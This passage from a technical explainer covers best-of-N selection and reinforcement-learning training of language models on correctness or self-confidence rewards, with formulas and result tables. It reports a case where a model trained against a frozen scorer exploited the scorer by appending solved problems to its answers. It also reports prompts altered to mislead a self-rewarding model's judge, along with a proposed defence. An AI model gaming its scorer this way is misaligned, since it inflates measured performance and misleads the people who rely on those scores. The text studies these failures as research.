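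2. For n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, compute the average reward of best-of-n, and subtract the cost of wrong answers and of sampling.
3. Choose the smallest n whose result is not clearly worse than the best one, using the differences on each prompt to judge what counts as clear.
4. Check that n on a second set of prompts. The highest of several noisy averages is usually too high.
5. On the same pools, try a weighted vote, Majority of the Bests or softened selection.
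6. Read the wrong answers with the highest scores in the largest pools. If many share a fault, a filter may help more than a different N.

One of the step scorers that Zhang and colleagues tested illustrates the third step. When it selected among Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MATH500 problems, accuracy was 51.0% with 8 candidates, 51.4% with 16, 48.8% with 32 and 48.4% with 128. A developer should choose 8, since the gain at 16 is well within the noise.

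Changing the model that writes the answers requires repeating the measurement. Gao and colleagues found that reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and so at almost the same N, for generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection. But they tested only two sizes and used a large reward model instead of human judges, so this is weak evidence that an old N will suit a new model.

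Stroebl and colleagues found that answers that pass a pass/fail check are more reliable when they come from stronger models, while Iyengar reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. Both can be true because a stronger model also writes fewer wrong answers. Suppose a new model raises p from 0.2 to 0.8, but its mistakes are subtler and f rises from 0.05 to 0.2. With t still at 0.9, the share of passing answers that are right rises from 82% to 95%. A developer who kept the old value of f would expect 99% and would underestimate the number of wrong answers reaching users by a factor of almost four.

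## Training the model on reward or on its own confidence

Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, so every prompt needs a new pool of candidates. Training can instead make good answers more probable, so that a single sample is more often good enough. Developers do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can be a task reward, such as whether the final answer is correct, or the model's own confidence.

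### One update on a task reward

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the standard formula for policy-gradient training. If J is the average reward, each update moves the model's parameters in the direction

∇J = E[advantage(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x)],

where ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. An answer's advantage measures how much better it is than some baseline. If the advantage is positive, the update raises the answer's log-probability, and if it is negative, the update lowers it. GRPO, the method in most of the experiments below, draws a group of answers to one prompt and uses

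advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Because each answer is compared with the average for its own prompt, it gains nothing from the prompt being easy. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The earlier example with three possible answers shows what one update does. Answer A was the mode but had a reward of only 0.4, while the best answer, B, was slightly less probable. Suppose training could adjust the three probabilities independently. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for one type of policy gradient, an update then multiplies each probability by e^(η × advantage) and rescales them to add up to one. In this example, the step size η is 1 and the advantage is the reward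 minus the average reward of 0.51.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after | Log-probability before | Log-probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.11 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.92 | −1.10 |
| B | 1 | +0.49 | 0.35 | 0.53 | −1.05 | −0.64 |
| C | 0 | −0.51 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −1.39 | −1.97 |

B is now the mode, so choosing by log-probability from a large pool would return the best answer instead of A. After k such updates, an answer's log-probability is

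original log-probability + kη × reward + a constant,

where the constant is the same for all answers to the prompt. The reward term grows with every update and the original preferences do not, so the ranking by log-probability approaches the ranking by reward.

A real model falls short of this. It uses the same parameters for all its answers, so raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others, including answers to other prompts. It also learns only from the answers it samples.

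### Does log-probability rank candidates better afterwards?

The evidence from real models is mostly indirect. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that after GRPO training, right answers on MATH500 had higher self-certainty than wrong ones. But the comparison pools answers to different problems, so the difference may mostly reflect the model's greater confidence on easy problems. Zenn and Geiping found that the correlation tends to be more positive where accuracy is higher, which also suggests an improvement but doesn't show that training causes it.

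Less encouragingly, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training on correctness mainly favours answers that were already probable under the original model, whether or not they are right. When the right answers to a problem start out improbable, training tends to make them even less probable. This would be expected if the model rarely generates those answers and so is rarely rewarded for them.

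This training makes a model's samples less diverse. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) tracked token probabilities during GRPO and found that the sampled token was increasingly the model's most probable one, while the gap between it and lower-ranked tokens widened. Drawing a large pool of samples therefore helps less. Reward tuning had a similar effect in the captioning experiment, where the untuned model's best caption was better than the tuned model's once the pool exceeded about 100.

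*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training usually reranks tokens that were already likely under the original model, but can also make an improbable first word dominant. On the same AIME problems, a model trained on mathematics was most likely to begin with "Alright" or "To", while one trained on following instructions was most likely to begin with "Answer".

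Training can also raise coverage. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model had to find the exact sequence of activities that makes up the best schedule. Training raised its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts from 14% to 64%. On a second task, finding increasing subsequences, the trained models gave correct final answers more consistently but remained poor at finding the exact sequence. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning.

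### Using confidence as the reward

Training on correctness requires problems with known answers or tests. Two methods from May 2025 replace these with a confidence score. Intuitor, by Zhao and colleagues, is GRPO with self-certainty as the reward. For each problem the model writes several answers, and training favours those with above-average self-certainty. A KL-divergence penalty limits how far the model drifts from the original.

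They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems. For comparison, they trained it on correct answers and on agreement with the most common answer in each group. The figures are percentages of problems solved. LiveCodeBench tests code writing, and CRUXEval tests whether a model can predict a program's output.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
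| GRPO, correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO, most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor came close to GRPO in mathematics and did better on code, which wasn't part of its training. With the 7-billion-parameter model, both methods raised MATH500 accuracy from 63.6% to 75.0%. But rewarding correct answers worked almost no better here than rewarding the most common answer, so these results partly reflect how little this model needed labels to improve on MATH.

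Confidence may be more useful as a first stage of training. One pass through the data with Intuitor followed by one with GRPO reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes of GRPO, a difference of 14 problems. Averaging the two methods' advantages in a single stage did no better than GRPO alone.

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) present RENT, which uses the negative average token entropy as the reward. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

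To check whether the models had only learned to format their answers correctly, they also trained each one with a reward for formatting alone. RENT beat this control in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the format reward scored 77.4% on MATH500 and 15.6% on AIME.

However, on every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, without the answers. This is a fair test if a developer plans to adapt the model to a fixed set of questions, but it doesn't show that the model will do better on new ones. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, RENT scored 9.9 points higher than the format reward for Mistral, higher by one point or less for two Qwen models, and slightly lower for the other three models.

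### The biases return in training

Training on a score amplifies its errors. If a flawed answer scores highly, a selector can pick it only when it is in the pool, but training teaches the model to produce more answers like it. Zhao and colleagues tried several alternatives to Intuitor, and all of them failed.

| What training maximised | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | Answers became very short and accuracy fell sharply |
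| Mean log-probability | Answers became too long and training became unstable |
| Negative entropy | A small base model soon wrote the same character for every prompt |
| Self-certainty, optimised directly | Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed |
| Self-certainty under a frozen copy of the original model | After about 100 updates, the model added solved problems to its answers |

The first two failures match the biases that the sum and the mean show in selection. The entropy result seems to conflict with RENT's gains, but the model that collapsed had not been instruction-tuned and already wrote a lot of repetitive text. With a somewhat larger base model, training on entropy initially worked as well as training on self-certainty, but performance then declined steadily.

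Direct optimisation uses self-certainty as a loss, so it adjusts the parameters to make the token distributions more peaked. Intuitor uses self-certainty only to compare answers in a group, then raises the probability of the higher-scoring answers. Training can still inflate the model's confidence this way, but less directly.

The frozen copy failed because the model learned to exploit a flaw in a scorer that never changed. After answering the question, the model appended another problem and its solution, which the scorer rated as highly predictable. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't guarantee stability. Intuitor itself was sensitive to the learning rate on the 7-billion-parameter model.

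### Early gains and later decline

Zhang and colleagues trained for longer, using self-certainty, entropy and mean log-probability as rewards. The table shows MATH500 accuracy (%) with self-certainty as the reward.

| Updates | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 62.1 |
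| 40 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 64.6 | 59.1 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 67.0 | 49.6 |

After 80 updates, four of the five models were worse than before training. The exception had already been trained heavily on mathematics. The choice of reward also mattered. With entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B was still at 78.8% after 80 updates.

Much of the early gain was formatting. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B gave 291 right answers on MATH500, but 31 of them were in the wrong format and didn't count. After 20 updates it gave 289 right answers, all but one in the right format. Its score had risen by almost six points without any increase in the number of problems it could solve. After 40 updates, the number of right answers had dropped to 261. (The text of *No Free Lunch* gives 235, but this appears to be the number of wrong answers, because the detailed counts and the reported accuracy both imply 261.)

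Some of the wasted answers came from too much checking. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer after about 2,900 tokens, then looked for another method and ran out of tokens before stating its result. After 40 training updates, it solved the same problem briefly and correctly. By 80 updates, it was making mistakes that a check would have caught. For example, when asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, it added the terms incorrectly and stopped. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" made up 5.4% of its output before training and 3.4% afterwards.

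Initial entropy roughly predicted which models would improve. Zhang and colleagues averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture on self-certainty. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.436 or below improved little or not at all. RENT achieved gains with instruction-tuned models, so this threshold doesn't apply generally.

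### Where sharpening turns harmful

If the reward in the three-answer example is log-probability itself and η is 1, each update squares every answer's probability and rescales the results. Repeated updates produce the sharpened distribution with α equal to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

| Updates | Average reward, trained on reward | Average reward, trained on log-probability | Probability of A, trained on log-probability |
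|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

As with sharpening, training on log-probability helps only until C is rare. On a prompt whose most probable answer is right, the same training would keep helping. A model improves overall if the gains on such prompts outweigh the losses on the others.

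He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, similarly found that rewards based on confidence or on agreement among answers all sharpened the model's initial preferences, and that accuracy rose and then fell with each. The timing of the fall depended more on the original model than on the details of the method. Training on a small dataset avoided collapse, which may help explain RENT's results, since most of its benchmarks have 500 problems or fewer. He, Zuo and colleagues also suggest using the number of updates before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on correct answers.

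However, sharpening alone can't explain the worst declines. It doesn't change which answer is most probable for each prompt, so a model that solved most problems before training should still solve many of them afterwards.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which a rare wrong answer ends up displacing the right one. The model initially gives 80% probability to a wrong answer with low confidence, 19% to the right answer with medium confidence, and 1% to another wrong answer with high confidence. Training on self-certainty first displaces the common wrong answer, which raises the right answer's probability to 52%. That probability peaks when the two wrong answers are equally probable, then falls towards zero as the rare answer displaces both of the others.

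### When accuracy fell to zero

Lu and colleagues also observed a complete collapse in practice when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor's reward. Between updates 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero as its self-certainty rose. The decline was smaller in another of their comparisons, where Intuitor's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 62.7%.

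One problem required finding the divisors of 284. The trained model calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list, then repeated the incomplete list several times as a check. Its self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 when an earlier version answered correctly.

Lu and colleagues suspected that the average hides important differences between tokens. They sorted each answer's tokens into bands by self-certainty and trained a separate model on the average of each band.

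| Band used as the reward | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest 10% | Rapid early gain, then a large decline |
| Middle (45–55%) | High peak |
| Lowest 10% | Kept more of its early gain, ending near 60% |

A likely reason is that the highest band contains easily predicted tokens, such as repeated text, so the model can raise that score without reasoning any better. The lowest band covers the points where the model is least sure, so its score is harder to raise by adding routine text.

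Their method, Selective Internal Feedback, requires an answer to be more confident than others across most of the range.

1. Sort each answer's tokens by self-certainty and average them in ten windows of 100 tokens, from the most certain to the least.
2. Compare every pair of answers to the same prompt. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each answer that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
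4. Leave out answers shorter than 550 tokens, and skip the prompt if all remaining answers have the same reward.

When all eight answers are long enough, an answer must beat six of the other seven to be rewarded. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The comparison favours Intuitor and GRPO, because their figures are for the best version of each, chosen using a labelled validation set, while the new method's figures are for the end of training.

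| Model | Untrained | Intuitor | Selective Internal Feedback | GRPO, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

Simpler changes didn't prevent the collapse. With 40% of the answers randomly left out, Intuitor's accuracy still fell from 72.7% to 15.1%. With only the two most confident answers to each prompt rewarded, accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. These controls suggest that the windows and the selective updates matter, although Lu and colleagues ran each control only once. Surprisingly, a method without labels beat GRPO, which used the correct answers, on both Qwen models. All the methods shared the same training settings, which may not have suited GRPO.

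Confidence keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training. Lu and colleagues tried skipping updates when self-certainty, entropy or another measure crossed a threshold, but this lowered peak accuracy and prevented only part of the decline, if any. Testing the model on a small set of labelled problems every ten updates or so is more reliable. This also takes far fewer labels than training on correct answers.

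### When the model judges its own answers

A model can also be trained on its own written judgements. In self-rewarding optimisation, it writes several answers, judges which are better, and trains on those preferences, so each round changes both its answers and its judgements. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines when this loop breaks down. It measures how often the model's judgements of its own current answers agree with GPT-5's, and calls this self-reward fidelity.

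In a safety task, Llama-3.1-8B started with a fidelity of 84.8%, and GPT-5 accepted 89.9% of its answers. Zhu and colleagues then reversed some of the model's correct judgements and trained it for three rounds.

| Initial fidelity | Change in acceptable answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no reversals) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

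A judge that was right almost three quarters of the time still made the model much worse. The range of agreement in which improvement turned to decline was different for Llama-3.2-3B, so a developer can't rely on one minimum level.

They repeated the training with a frozen judge to see how much of the harm came from the loop. When training started from 72.1% fidelity, the share of acceptable answers fell by 12.8 points between the first and third rounds if the judge changed with the model, and by 0.1 points if the judge was frozen. Most of the damage therefore came from the model becoming a worse judge as it learned from its own mistakes.

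In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the frozen scorer was the one that failed. The two results are compatible because a frozen scorer can't get worse but also can't adapt once the model learns to exploit a weakness in it. Zhu and colleagues trained for only three rounds, which left less time for this to happen.

The loop also depends on its training prompts. When Zhu and colleagues altered only the prompts to mislead the judge, the share of acceptable answers from Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to as low as 32.1%. As a defence, they propose using a small set of test judgements to find which parameter changes affect the judge most, then removing those changes from each update. They report that this made training more robust to such prompts and kept the benefits of ordinary self-rewarding training.

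### Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model too confident

Supervised fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, can make a model overconfident. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on correct answers to MATH problems, without worked solutions. They used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), which always falls as the probability of the correct answer rises. The table gives coverage on the test problems, in per cent.

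| Passes through the training data | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 256 | N ≈ 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

More training improved results from a single attempt but made results from large pools of attempts much worse. The model became more confident in its first choice on the test problems, and most of those choices were wrong. Later in training, the easiest training problems reduced coverage the most.

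A test with two problems shows how this can happen. One model always solves the first and never the second, so its coverage is 50% for any N. Another has a 10% chance of solving either problem on each attempt, so its expected coverage is only 10% with one attempt but over 99% with 50.

Their remedy, Direct Coverage Optimization, trains on the probability of finding the correct answer at least once in N draws:

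loss = −log[1 − (1 − p)^N],

where p is the model's probability for the correct answer. The update is the ordinary cross-entropy update multiplied by

F = N·p·(1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N].

At N = 1, F is always 1, which gives ordinary fine-tuning. At N = 256, F is 0.88 if p is 0.001, 0.21 if p is 0.01, and about 0.00003 if p is 0.05. Once 256 draws are almost certain to include the right answer, training stops making that answer more probable, and the model learns from harder examples instead.

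Training worked best with roughly the same N that the system would later use. When the training data included worked solutions, Chen and colleagues estimated p from samples, because many solutions can lead to the same answer. After five passes through the data, training with N = 64 raised coverage at 64 samples from 60.9% to 64.3% but lowered single-sample accuracy from 9.9% to 7.8%.

For formal proofs, they applied the limit to each step. On the MiniF2F benchmark, the model trained with the best setting proved 39.5% of the theorems with about 4,000 attempts per theorem, compared with 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Five models trained with different limits, one of them with no limit, together proved 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model given the same total number of attempts.

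These gains are in coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, so they help the user only if a selector can find the right answer. A proof checker can do this, so the lower single-sample accuracy matters little when one is available. If the system returns one sample or selects by log-probability, ordinary fine-tuning is the better choice, because the system would not return most of the extra right answers.
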